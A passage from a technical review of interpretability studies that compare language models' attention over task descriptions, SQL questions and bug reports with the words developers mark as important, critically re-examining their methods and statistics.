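| SHAP | 30.6% / 41.5% / 48.0% | 0.11 / 0.18 / 0.16 |
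| Input times gradient, reading | 37.9% / 47.3% / 48.2% | 0.21 / 0.30 / 0.22 |
| Input times gradient, writing | 38.3% / 47.9% / 49.2% | 0.22 / 0.31 / 0.24 |
| Saliency, reading | 37.5% / 46.0% / 48.0% | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.22 |
| Saliency, writing | 37.5% / 46.7% / 49.0% | 0.21 / 0.29 / 0.24 |
| First-layer weights, reading | 24.6% / 42.7% / 50.5% | 0.01 / 0.20 / 0.22 |
| First-layer weights, writing | 26.9% / 43.4% / 50.5% | 0.05 / 0.21 / 0.22 |
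| Last-layer weights, reading | 28.8% / 46.6% / 51.0% | 0.07 / 0.26 / 0.23 |
| Last-layer weights, writing | 30.9% / 47.2% / 51.4% | 0.10 / 0.27 / 0.24 |
| All layers' weights, reading | 24.4% / 39.8% / 50.3% | 0.00 / 0.14 / 0.22 |
| All layers' weights, writing | 33.2% / 46.4% / 51.0% | 0.12 / 0.25 / 0.23 |

At top-5, word replacement has an F1 of 45.7 per cent, the gradient methods about 38, SHAP 30.6 and the self-attention methods between 24 and 33. A random list of words would score about 29 on an average MBPP task, so the same models are well above chance by one method and at or below it by another. Word replacement and SHAP both alter the text, yet their scores are 15 points apart, about twice the gap between word replacement and the gradient methods.

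Kou and colleagues write that word replacement has the highest agreement on both measures at top-5 and top-10, but in their table five other methods have a higher alpha at top-10. Word replacement has 0.26, and the highest is input times gradient with 0.31. At top-20, word replacement has the highest F1 of the twelve methods but the lowest alpha.

Part of this disagreement is probably a calculation error. For CodeParrot at top-20, word replacement has a precision of 36.6 per cent, a recall of 90.2 per cent and an alpha of 0.12. Last-layer weights over the reading steps have almost the same precision and recall, 37.0 and 90.2 per cent, but an alpha of 0.26. Once precision and recall are fixed, a pooled alpha depends only on how many tokens neither side selected, and an alpha of 0.26 requires about a quarter more tokens per marked token than 0.12 does. Partial credit for overlapping phrases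 loosens this link, but probably not enough to double alpha. The two calculations may have covered different stretches of text, for instance if only one included the function header. If so, alphas from different kinds of method are not comparable, and neither word replacement nor gradients can be said to agree best with developers at top-10.

### How far one model's score can swing

CodeParrot, the weakest model in the group at programming, solves 3.6 per cent of the tasks. Its agreement with human labellers (alpha at top-10) is 0.17 when attention is computed with SHAP and 0.48 when it is computed from last-layer weights. Researchers who used only the last layer would have reported that CodeParrot came fairly close to the agreement among the labellers themselves, which is 0.64 to 0.73.

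The order of the models changes as well. These are their F1 scores at top-5:

| Model | Word replacement | Input times gradient, writing | First-layer weights, reading | Last-layer weights, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 47.1% | 39.5% | 9.0% | 28.6% |
| CodeParrot | 46.9% | 50.6% | 30.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-J | 45.2% | 36.9% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| PolyCoder | 45.0% | 33.6% | 36.4% | 20.3% |
| InCoder | 44.3% | 30.7% | 41.5% | 35.6% |

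The models rank in a different order in every column. The five are within three points of one another under word replacement, but they span 35 points under first-layer weights, where InCoder ranks highest despite being last in the first column.

The scores of 6 and 9 per cent are far below chance, and a likely reason is the attention sink, in which transformers put a large share of their attention weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. Many MBPP descriptions open with "Write a function", and a top-5 list made up of those tokens would miss every important word. Distance also affects attention weight. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged self-attention weights over all layers and heads in three small language models. The weight on a token 50 positions back was 79 to 90 per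 cent lower than on a token 5 positions back, depending on the model.

Another reason for the low overlap, according to Kou and colleagues, is that self-attention is only part of a transformer. Feed-forward layers between the self-attention steps process each position separately and also shape the output.

### Choosing a method by its agreement with people

Kou and colleagues recommend trying word replacement first, because its scores agree best with the programmers' labels. This is sensible advice for producing highlights that programmers find plausible. But choosing a method this way is circular if the question is whether models rely on the same words as programmers, because the method is selected for showing that they do.

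Suppose a model is given the task "Return the largest even number in the list, or zero if there is none", ignores "even", and writes code that returns the largest number. An accurate method of computing attention would give "even" a score near zero, and so would disagree with a developer who marked the word as important. A method that always highlights adjectives, regardless of what the model does, would agree with the developer. Anyone who chose the method that agreed better with the developer would therefore choose the inaccurate one and wrongly conclude that the model had relied on "even".

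The rule could even favour a method that never runs a model. Picking content words at random would reach a precision of about 55 per cent on an average MBPP task, while word replacement averages 50 per cent over the five open models. People also do not always prefer the method that overlaps more with the labels. Participants in the researchers' user study liked SHAP's highlights better than those of a gradient method with more overlap.

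Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by choosing the method for computing attention before they look at the programmers' labels. They could pick the method that scores best on comprehensiveness, which measures how often the code breaks when the method's top words are removed, and only then compare those words with the programmers'. Researchers developed several tests of this kind during the debate over attention weights.

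### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument over whether attention weights show a model's reasons began in 2019 with older, simpler models. Most were classifiers built on LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. A single attention layer gave each word a weight, and the model combined its representations of the words in those proportions to choose a label, such as "positive" for a film review. Because each word had one weight, the weights were easy to interpret as the model's reasons.

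Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, using eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. The weights correlated only weakly with either measure, although the two measures correlated well with each other. Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights of trained models, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights easily on many datasets. They argued that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can be trusted as the reason for it.

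Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero instead. They tested classifiers for topics and review ratings, and in their main experiments the final attention layer weighted whole sentences. For each text, they zeroed the highest sentence weight, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the predicted label changed. They did the same with the weight of a random sentence. In 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither change affected the label. In 8 to 12 per cent, zeroing the highest weight changed the label but zeroing the random one did not. The opposite result was much rarer.

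Serrano and Smith also removed items from the top of a ranking down until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradient often needed far fewer. In ten of sixteen models, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention weights are a noisy indicator of importance.

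Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, without retraining the model that normally computes them. The film reviews in the data average 179 tokens, and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights give nearly the same result. Finding one such set does not show that a working model would produce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible.

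They proposed four tests:

- They trained the models with equal weights on all words. On two news datasets F1 hardly fell (0.964 to 0.960 and 0.942 to 0.934), so these tasks barely need attention and can't show whether it explains anything. On diabetes diagnoses it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the models from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. The variation was small for short film reviews but large for patients without diabetes.
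- They gave the trained weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes data this model had an F1 of 0.753, against 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. In the simpler model, they lowered F1 to 0.503 on the diabetes data, though on anaemia diagnoses they did as well as the originals.

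The trained weights therefore carry some information about which words matter, which is a weaker claim than that they explain a particular prediction.

Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would use attention weights to show a model's developer which input words mattered most. Gradient methods and word removal measure this directly and take the whole computation into account, and computing a gradient takes one extra line of code. The two researchers also found it odd that others judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients instead. They acknowledged that gradients have limits too, since a list of word scores can explain a deep network only in a narrow sense.

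None of these experiments involved writing code, so their results may not apply to it. Bastings and Filippova cite evidence that random attention weights barely harm text classification, while equal weights make translation much worse. Generating code from a task description is more like translation, because each part of the output depends on particular parts of the input.

Work on current kinds of language model partly supports both sides. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the raw attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. This raised the weights on these tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. If higher weight meant more influence, predictions should have shifted in a consistent direction. GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model showed no effect, a larger LLaMA model did slightly worse, and OPT-1.3B showed gains and losses that cancelled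 out. However, they confirmed the higher weights only for tokens 5 positions away, while they looked for effects at distances of 40 to 90. They ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds.

Averaging attention weights over heads is unreliable because it treats every head as equally informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead learns how much weight to give each head, using experiments that remove parts of the text and measure the effect on the output. This method performs about as well as methods that need many removals for every new text, with much less computation. The six self-attention methods in Kou and colleagues' comparison all weight every head equally. Their low scores are therefore evidence against equal weighting, but they don't show how well a learned combination would score. A learned combination also avoids circularity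 because it is fitted to changes in the model's output, not to human labels.

### How perturbation goes wrong

Removal is thus the standard against which researchers judge other methods, but it has faults of its own.

Repeated information can hide a word's importance. One HumanEval task asks for a function that inserts a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list. The description also contains an example, in which inserting 4 into 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 4, 2, 4, 3. Akli, Cordy and colleagues deleted the phrase but kept the example, from which a model can still work out the rule (*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, 2026).

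Akli and colleagues deleted one requirement per task in this way and tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Pass@1 fell by an average of 11.8 points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench is a collection of contest problems that repeat much of their information across prose, constraints, examples and format rules. The researchers attribute the difference to this redundancy.

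Their counts of individual tasks suggest a smaller role for it. After deletion, an average model failed 24 (20 per cent) of the HumanEval tasks it had solved with the full text, and 38.7 (15 per cent) of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Deletion also turned failures into successes, which added about 3 points to Pass@1 on both collections. Most of the gap between the drops of 11.8 and 0.9 points arises because the models had solved 73 per cent of the HumanEval tasks but only 24 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks, so a much smaller share of the LiveCodeBench tasks could change from success to failure. The researchers also support their explanation with last-layer self-attention weights, 30 to 50 per cent of which fall on the format rules and examples in LiveCodeBench, but this is weak evidence given the dispute over such weights.

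Removing words in groups addresses the problem of redundancy. SHAP removes many different combinations of words, while Serrano and Smith removed more and more items until the output changed.

Altered text can also change a model's output simply because it is odd. Dangal and Shakya replaced the prepositions before a target word with line breaks and, as a control, did the same to an equal number of random content words. Replacing the prepositions lowered the target word's probability by 0.088 in OPT-1.3B and by 0.012 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT, this drop was larger than the control's at 16 of the 21 distances they tested. In LLaMA it was never larger, so without the control they might have concluded that prepositions have a special role there too. Line breaks have a meaning of their own in some models, so a more neutral replacement would have been better.

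For task descriptions, the equivalent control is to damage words that should not matter. Akli and colleagues added typing errors and formatting faults, which lowered Pass@1 on HumanEval by an average of 1.5 points. A missing requirement lowered it by 11.8 points, so damage alone explains little of that loss. Replacement text should also read naturally, which is hard to achieve with deletions. An independent model rated 61 per cent of the shortened LiveCodeBench problems as text a developer might plausibly write, compared with at least 96 per cent of the texts with vaguer wording or formatting faults.

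Random variation in the output can look like the influence of a word, as the GPT-4 results on the Python tasks may illustrate. To measure this variation, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, had models write five programs for each requirement and counted the pairs that differed in the result of at least one test. With clear HumanEval requirements, 14 per cent of GPT-4's pairs differed, and the other models ranged from 6 to 24 per cent. With ambiguous versions, GPT-4's share rose to 28 per cent, so about half of the disagreement existed before the text was changed.

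Word scores can allow for this by comparing how much programs vary between two texts with how much they vary within one. If a model writes five programs for the original description and five for the altered one, there are 25 pairs across the two texts and 10 within the original. If the two programs behave differently in 30 per cent of the pairs across the texts and 14 per cent of the pairs within the original, only the 16-point difference is evidence that the altered word mattered. Scores can also vary with the sample of texts. Dangal and Shakya's estimates changed by up to a factor of two when they repeated the same experiment, which they attributed to their small samples of 5 to 100 texts.

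Measuring behaviour this way also avoids counting harmless rewrites as change, as BLEU does. Programs that differ only in a variable name count as identical, while the list 3, 8, 11 distinguishes a program that returns the largest even number from one that returns the largest odd number. Comparing outputs is better than comparing passes and fails, because two wrong programs can fail the same test in different ways. The inputs also have to trigger the behaviour that the word describes, so a test for "none" needs a list without even numbers.

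### Testing the code without scoring any words

Comparing behaviour doesn't require word scores. A researcher can reword a description without changing its meaning, separately change one decisive word, and check the code the model writes in each case. A model that relies on the meaning should still solve the reworded task, and its code should change to match the new word.

Several studies have covered parts of this. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) extends the deletion test to MBPP, where removing a requirement lowers the Pass@1 of ten models by 5.1 to 10.8 points. Yang and colleagues made requirements ambiguous, for example by asking for the product of "the digits" when the task needs only the odd ones. Pass@1 fell by an average of 7.2 points across six models released between 2023 and January 2025, or about 4.2 without GPT-4. On one collection, GPT-4 lost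 28 to 31 points for each of four very different kinds of ambiguity, while no other model lost more than 11. Such a large, uniform drop looks more like a fault in the set-up than a reaction to particular words.

These tests show that missing or unclear information lowers a model's performance, as it would a developer's. Rewording the task reveals more, because a developer would write the same function either way. Akli and colleagues replaced precise words with vaguer ones, such as "arrange" for "sort", and gave functions and their inputs less informative names. Pass@1 fell by 7.1 points on HumanEval. For Claude Sonnet 4, rewording the description barely changed Pass@1 (95.7 to 96.3 per cent), but also changing the function name lowered it to 89.0. The model evidently uses the name, which a comparison limited to the words of the description would miss.

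Translating a task description changes its words but should not change the task. In *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same programming problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. Median accuracy differed between the best and worst languages by 3.6 to 6.6 points for open models and by 2.7 to 15.6 points for closed models, depending on the problem set.

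Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, tested models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama families on both altered tasks and reworded descriptions. They used 378 short tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests, and 1,140 harder ones from BigCodeBench. To alter the tasks, GPT-5 changed one element of each reference solution, such as a condition or a data transformation, and rewrote the description to match with as few other changes as possible. Four programmers reviewed the new tasks and judged 91 per cent of those from MBPP+ and 79 per cent of those from BigCodeBench about as difficult as the originals. In a separate control, GPT-5 reworded the original descriptions without changing the tasks themselves.

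| Average relative fall in tasks solved | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded, same meaning | 0.000 | 0.054 |
| One element of the logic changed | 0.118 | 0.459 |

A relative fall of 0.459 means that a model that solved 50 of the original tasks would solve about 27 of the changed ones. The old solution no longer does what the new description asks, so a model has to use the changed words to succeed. The larger models generally managed this on the short tasks, where Llama-3.1-70B solved about 70 per cent of both the original and the changed tasks. On BigCodeBench, it solved 37 per cent fewer of the changed tasks than of the originals. Another analysis, *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), fits this pattern. Among tasks that models consistently failed, it reports only one case in HumanEval and none in MBPP where a model mistook the task for a different type of problem, but 20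 in LiveCodeBench and 24 in the hard part of BigCodeBench.

A failure on a changed task has at least two possible causes. The model may have solved the familiar original task instead, or it may have attempted the new task and written faulty code. Zhang and colleagues compared the new program with the old solution, but similarity is indirect evidence because correct programs for similar tasks also resemble each other. Running the failed program on the original task's tests would give more direct evidence. If it passes them, the model solved the old task despite the changed word.

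## Database questions: attention when models write SQL

If a model fails because it attends to the wrong words, its attention should overlap less with developers' attention on the tasks it gets wrong than on those it solves. Ning, Tian and colleagues tested this on database questions in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2023). Kou and colleagues did not test it on their Python tasks.

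### From a question to a query

A database stores data in tables, and its schema lists the tables and their columns. People retrieve the data with queries in a language called SQL. In text-to-SQL, a model receives a plain-language question and a schema, and writes the query. Suppose a college has a single table called `enrolments`:

| student | course | year |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Databases | 2024 |
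| Ben | Databases | 2024 |
| Ana | Statistics | 2024 |
| Ben | Logic | 2023 |
| Cem | Logic | 2023 |

The question is "Which courses had at least two students in 2024?", and a correct query is:

```sql
SELECT course FROM enrolments
WHERE year = 2024
GROUP BY course
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 2
```

The query keeps the rows for 2024, groups them by course and returns the courses with two or more rows, here only Databases. A model that overlooks "in 2024" leaves out the second line and returns Databases and Logic. One that overlooks "at least two" leaves out the last line and returns Databases and Statistics. One that reads "at least two" as "more than two" writes `> 2` and returns nothing. *SQLoom* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this last confusion as an example of a small error in the query that changes the answer. All three wrong queries run without an error message, so a user who doesn't read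 SQL has no warning.

Words correspond to pieces of code more directly in SQL than in Python. In *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020) took 11,276 questions about Wikipedia tables and linked words in them to fragments of the correct queries. They linked 49.8 per cent of the words, comparatives and superlatives most often. Programmers marked only about a quarter of the words in the Python descriptions.

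### SmBoP and two SQL experts

Ning and colleagues measured the attention of SmBoP, a specialised parser that dates from 2021, before general-purpose language models took over writing SQL. In SmBoP, a transformer reads the question and the schema. The parser then builds small pieces of SQL and combines them into larger ones, using fixed rules to discard invalid combinations. Self-attention weights and gradients would describe only the transformer, so the researchers treated the whole parser as a black box. They replaced words with alternatives from BERT and measured how the output changed.

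The 200 questions came from Spider, a collection of about 10,000 questions on databases from many fields. The researchers chose 140 that SmBoP answered correctly and 60 that it got wrong, to match its accuracy of 69.5 per cent on Spider's test set.

Two SQL experts marked the words that contribute to the query, and left out words such as "all", "the" and "of". They worked in rounds of 25 questions and discussed their criteria after each round. After the third, their agreement was 0.67 on Fleiss' kappa and 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha. (For two people making yes-or-no marks on the same words, these measures should be almost identical, so the researchers must have calculated them differently or on different data.)

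The experts could see the correct query while they marked words in the question. Their labels therefore show which words that query depends on, and developers who had only the question might have marked different ones.

### Overlap from K = 1 to K = 20

Overlap is measured as recall, the share of the experts' words that appear among SmBoP's top K. When SmBoP splits a word into several tokens, the word's score is the sum of the tokens' scores. The table compares some of the recall values that Ning and colleagues report with the recall expected from random selection. The questions average 12 words, but the recall from random selection also depends on how much their lengths vary, so the last column assumes that half have 8 words and half have 16.

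| K | SmBoP | Random, all questions 12 words | Random, half 8 and half 16 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.302 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.491 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.649 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 0.776 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.898 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SmBoP's score of 0.138 at K = 1 is better than it looks, because a single word can cover only a fraction of the words the experts marked. If they marked six words in a typical question, in line with the share that Shi and colleagues linked, the highest possible score is a sixth, or 0.167. SmBoP's top word would then be a marked one about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random word. Its second word would be a marked one 56 per cent of the time and its third 43 per cent, so the preference for marked words seems to end after the first word or two.

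The values for long lists can't be right. A top-20 list includes every word of a question with up to 20 words, so it should cover all the marked words. Questions average 12 words, so those with more than 20 are too rare to bring the overall figure down to 0.898. Roughly a tenth of the marked words seem to be missing from SmBoP's lists, perhaps because of an error in matching its tokens to whole words. Such an error would lower the values for short lists too.

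Ning and colleagues conclude that the overlap is partial, and they call the 77.6 per cent at K = 12 consistent with SmBoP's accuracy of 70 per cent on the sample. But the two percentages are unrelated, because the researchers fixed the accuracy when they chose the sample, while the overlap ranges from 14 to 90 per cent depending on K.

### Correct and wrong queries

At every K from 1 to 20, overlap was significantly higher for the questions SmBoP answered correctly (p < 0.05). At K = 6 the p-value was 0.00015, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper doesn't name the statistical tests. The twenty results are much weaker evidence than twenty independent results would be, because each list contains all the shorter lists.

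When SmBoP fails, its top words tend to include fewer of the experts' words. Ning and colleagues set out to test whether attention to the wrong words is a source of errors, but this association can't establish that. They list studying only one possible cause in one model as a limitation.

Question length could explain much of the difference. One of Spider's easy questions, "What is the abbreviation for airline 'JetBlue Airways'?", has 8 words, while a hard one about students who live in Haiti or have a certain phone number has 20. Six words picked at random would cover, on average, 75 per cent of the marked words in the first question and 30 per cent in the second. If SmBoP fails more often on long questions, its overlap will be lower on its failures than on its successes, even if it favours marked words equally in both.

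The result at K = 20 suggests the same thing. For any question of up to 20 words, correct and wrong answers should both have an overlap of 1. A significant difference at this K must come from the few longer questions, or from the fault that removes some of the marked words. The researchers define overlap with K set to the number of words the experts marked in each question, which would remove most of the effect of length, but they report results only for fixed values of K. They also don't give the average length of the questions in each group.

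Difficulty could lower both accuracy and overlap in other ways. When a parser has low confidence in its query, replacing almost any word may change the query, which would make the parser's ranking of the words close to random. Comparing results within each of Spider's four difficulty levels would help separate these effects.

The method also partly produces this association. The experts marked the words that the correct query depends on. If SmBoP writes that query, replacing "2024" changes the year in it, so the word gets a high score. If SmBoP leaves out the condition on the year, replacing "2024" may not change the query. The low overlap then adds no information beyond the error itself, as with the missing "count" in the Python tasks.

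Some answers scored as wrong may be correct. For example, one failure that Ning and colleagues show is for the question "What are the different membership levels?" GPT-4's query lists the levels, but Spider's reference query counts them, so GPT-4's query counts as an error. Fu and colleagues found 378 flawed annotations in Spider's training data. An expert who sees a faulty reference query while marking words may also mark the wrong ones.

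### Types of error

Ning and colleagues also grouped the wrong queries by which part of the SQL was faulty, and found no significant difference in overlap between the groups. They describe the 40 queries in this analysis as all of SmBoP's failures, but the sample contained 60, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

Forty queries are too few to compare 13 types of error. The lowest average overlap was 0.19, for errors in LIMIT, which caps the number of rows returned. The highest was 0.34, for errors in LIKE, which searches for patterns in text. These are among the rarest errors that SmBoP makes. In a larger set of 431 wrong queries, the researchers found one LIMIT error and two LIKE errors. Both averages therefore probably come from only a few queries each, and the comparison could easily have missed real differences between the types.

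A low overlap therefore doesn't show a developer which part of a query to check. Scores for single words can be more useful. In an example from *The Interpretability Analysis of the Model Can Bring Improvements* (Zhang, 2025), a model was given a question about the grid total of "Ralf Schumacher racing over 53 laps" and searched for a driver called "Ralf Schumacher racing". Zhang scored each word's influence on the choice of the driver column using LIME, a perturbation method that removes random sets of words and fits a weighted sum to the results. "Ralf" and "Schumacher" scored 0.15 and 0.16, but "racing" scored −0.34, which suggests that it doesn't belong to the name.

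### Changing the attention

To test whether attention affects accuracy, researchers have to change what a model attends to. Shi and colleagues did this with an older kind of model, built on LSTMs. Its attention weights covered only 33.2 per cent of the experts' links between question words and SQL. The researchers then trained models both to match the experts' links and to write correct queries.

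| Training | Links from SQL to question words covered | Queries with the right result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct queries only | 33.2% | 56.9% |
| Also attention while writing SQL | 86.6% | 58.6% |
| Also attention between question and columns | 35.6% | 60.7% |
| Both, plus predicting the column for each word | 86.2% | 61.3% |

Training the attention the model uses while writing SQL more than doubled the overlap with the experts but raised accuracy by only 1.7 points. Training the attention between question words and columns raised accuracy by 3.8 points and barely changed that overlap. Matching words to the right columns seems to have helped more than attending to the experts' words while writing. The 3.8-point gain may not come from attention itself, though, because the links between words and columns also gave the model information about what each word refers to. Predicting columns, which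 doesn't train attention directly, raised accuracy by 1.3 points on its own.

### Large language models

No one appears to have repeated the comparison with SQL experts on a large language model. Ning and colleagues ruled out GPT-4 partly because they expected word replacement to take millions of calls. But replacing each word once in 200 questions of 12 words would take about 2,600 calls, or a few times that if the system calls the model several times per question. Kou and colleagues ran word replacement on GPT-4 for 1,138 longer descriptions of Python tasks.

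The closest recent work, *AttnLink* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compares a model's attention with the database schema. Song and colleagues gave language models a question and a list of columns, and asked them to copy the name of one relevant column. They ranked the columns by the self-attention weights at the last position of the prompt, using a single attention head chosen on 400 training examples. A score of 100 means that every needed column ranks above all the others. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with no extra training for this task, scored 92 on Spider and 80 on BIRD, a harder collection. Two standard search methods scored 79 and 80 on Spider, and 49 and 54 on BIRD. The model's attention weights therefore carry a lot of information about which columns are needed, but Song and colleagues did not examine which words of the question the model relied on.

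*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives better evidence on whether current models respond to a decisive phrase. It uses pairs of requests that differ only in one phrase and need different queries. For example, one request asks for the average of each film's daily rental price, and the other for the average price divided by the average rental period. If one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days, the answers are $2.00 and $1.50. Two models from OpenAI (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered such requests correctly in 80 to 98 per cent of 204 sets. They must have used the phrase that changed to do this.

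The same experiment included an ambiguous version of each request, such as "average rental price per day". When a model could answer both specific versions, it gave both answers to the ambiguous one only 15 to 58 per cent of the time. The ambiguous version lacks the word that would show which answer is wanted, so the model has not overlooked a word here.

Benchmarks can count such answers as errors. Xu and colleagues examined 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings, such as "Who is the tallest superhero?" when two heroes tie for first place. Accepting either reading raised the four models' accuracy from 25 to 57 per cent. If researchers relied on BIRD's reference answers in a new attention study, they would treat many of these answers as failures and then look for overlooked words to explain them.

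Misreading the question also accounts for only some of the failures. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026), by two of the researchers behind the SmBoP comparison, analysed the failures on BIRD of six language models, from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o classify the failures, and its labels were right in 88 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. It attributed 24.8 per cent to misunderstanding the question, 41.3 per cent to misunderstanding the database (for instance, searching for "California" where the table has "CA"), and 33.9 per cent to writing a faulty query despite understanding both. A model could attend to exactly the words an expert would mark and still make the last two kinds of error.

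Word replacement would need some care with these models. In *SQLStructEval* (2026), several models answered reworded versions of 200 Spider questions. GPT-5-mini produced an average of 13.2 differently structured queries per question, while Gemini 3 Pro produced 1.5. With a model like GPT-5-mini, replacing an unimportant word could change the text of the query a great deal. Comparing the queries' results instead, as with Python programs, works only if the two readings give different results on the database. In the college example, `>= 2` and `> 2` return the same courses unless some course has exactly two students.

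## Bug reports: attention when models write repairs

Two reports about the Python plotting library matplotlib, filed within a few months of each other, concern the same function and need the same fix. One names the error, includes code that triggers it and suggests a workaround. The other describes the problem indirectly, using ranges of values. Ehsani and colleagues gave both to GPT-4o-mini, which fixed only the bug described in the clearer report. They suspected that the two texts led the model to rely on different kinds of information.

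The researchers measured model attention on 319 bug reports and developer attention on 100 of them. The three models they tested date from 2025 and are much more capable than most of those in the Python and SQL comparisons.

### The bugs and the models

The bugs come from SWE-bench Verified (248 in Python) and Multi-SWE-bench (71 in Java), two collections of real bugs in public software projects. Ehsani and colleagues kept only bugs whose fix lies within a single function, and gave the model that function and the bug report. The model had to find the faulty lines in the function but didn't have to search the rest of the project. It wrote its patch at temperature 0, with reasoning switched off where possible.

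Anthropic's claude-4-sonnet repaired 65 per cent of the bugs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 52 per cent and Alibaba's qwen3-32b 41 per cent. Newer systems do much better on the Python collection. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a top score of 97 per cent, although the models it tests work as agents that can search the whole project and run commands.

### Attention to whole sections

The researchers scored the sections of each report with SHAP, then scaled the scores so that those for each report add up to 100.

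The table compares successful and failed repairs using Cliff's delta. Across all possible pairs of one successful and one failed repair, delta is the share in which the successful repair has the higher score minus the share in which the failed one does. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.50 means that the successful repair scores higher in 75 per cent of pairs.

| Section | Reports that have it | claude-4-sonnet | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-32b |
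|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug description | 319 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Reproduction steps | 133 | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Version information | 98 | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Expected behaviour | 97 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Additional information | 62 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Actual behaviour | 41 | −0.30 | −0.03 | −0.08 |

The description gets a larger share of the model's attention in successful repairs than in failed ones, while version information gets a larger share in failed repairs. Ehsani and colleagues call the version effect large in all three models, but for gpt-oss-20b it is small and not statistically significant. The two effects are also partly the same finding, because any share that version information gains must come from the other sections, which always include a description.

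The scaling makes the effects hard to interpret. If a report contains only a description, the description scores 100 whatever the model does with it. Suppose a model relies on descriptions equally in successful and failed repairs, but 70 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures come from description-only reports. That difference alone would produce a delta of 0.50. The real difference in the share of description-only reports is probably smaller, but it could still explain part of the effect, since shorter reports seem to be easier. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 441 reports from SWE-bench Verified, longer ones had lower odds of success, even after adjusting for difficulty and the size of the fix. *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (Khatib, Mathews and colleagues, 2026) found the same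 association across 87 repair agents.

Scaling also inflates tiny effects. If the description has a raw score of 0.01 and version information has 0.02, version information gets 67 of the 100 points, although neither section had much effect. As with SmBoP's SQL queries, a low-confidence answer may change after almost any edit. Irrelevant sections would then get a larger share of the points in failed repairs, even if they didn't cause the failures.

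### Spread-out and localised attention

For a finer analysis, Ehsani and colleagues masked single components of each report with qwen3-32b. A component is a sentence or a piece of code, such as a test or a stack trace (the list of function calls in progress when a program crashed). Reports have about nine components on average. The researchers coloured each component by how much the patch changed without it, and sorted the coloured reports into three patterns. They publish odds ratios and p-values rather than repair counts, but the p-values and group sizes imply these numbers:

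| Pattern | Reports | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out: several components affected the patch | 117 | 81 | 69% |
| Localised: mainly one component affected it | 138 | 22 | 16% |
| No component affected it | 64 | 27 | 42% |

An odds ratio compares the odds of success in one group with the odds in the rest. The published ratios are 2.07 for spread-out attention and 0.40 for localised attention, but the ratios calculated from the counts are 7.0 and 0.13. The regression behind the published figures probably rescaled or shrank its estimates. For example, the p-value for attention to test code implies that all five repairs in that group succeeded. That would make the ratio infinite, but the published ratio is 1.16. The real associations are therefore stronger than the published ratios.

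The pattern also appears in another model. The researchers repeated the analysis with gpt-oss-20b on the 71 Java bugs, and the same calculation gives 25 successful repairs out of 35 when attention was spread out and 2 out of 28 when it was localised.

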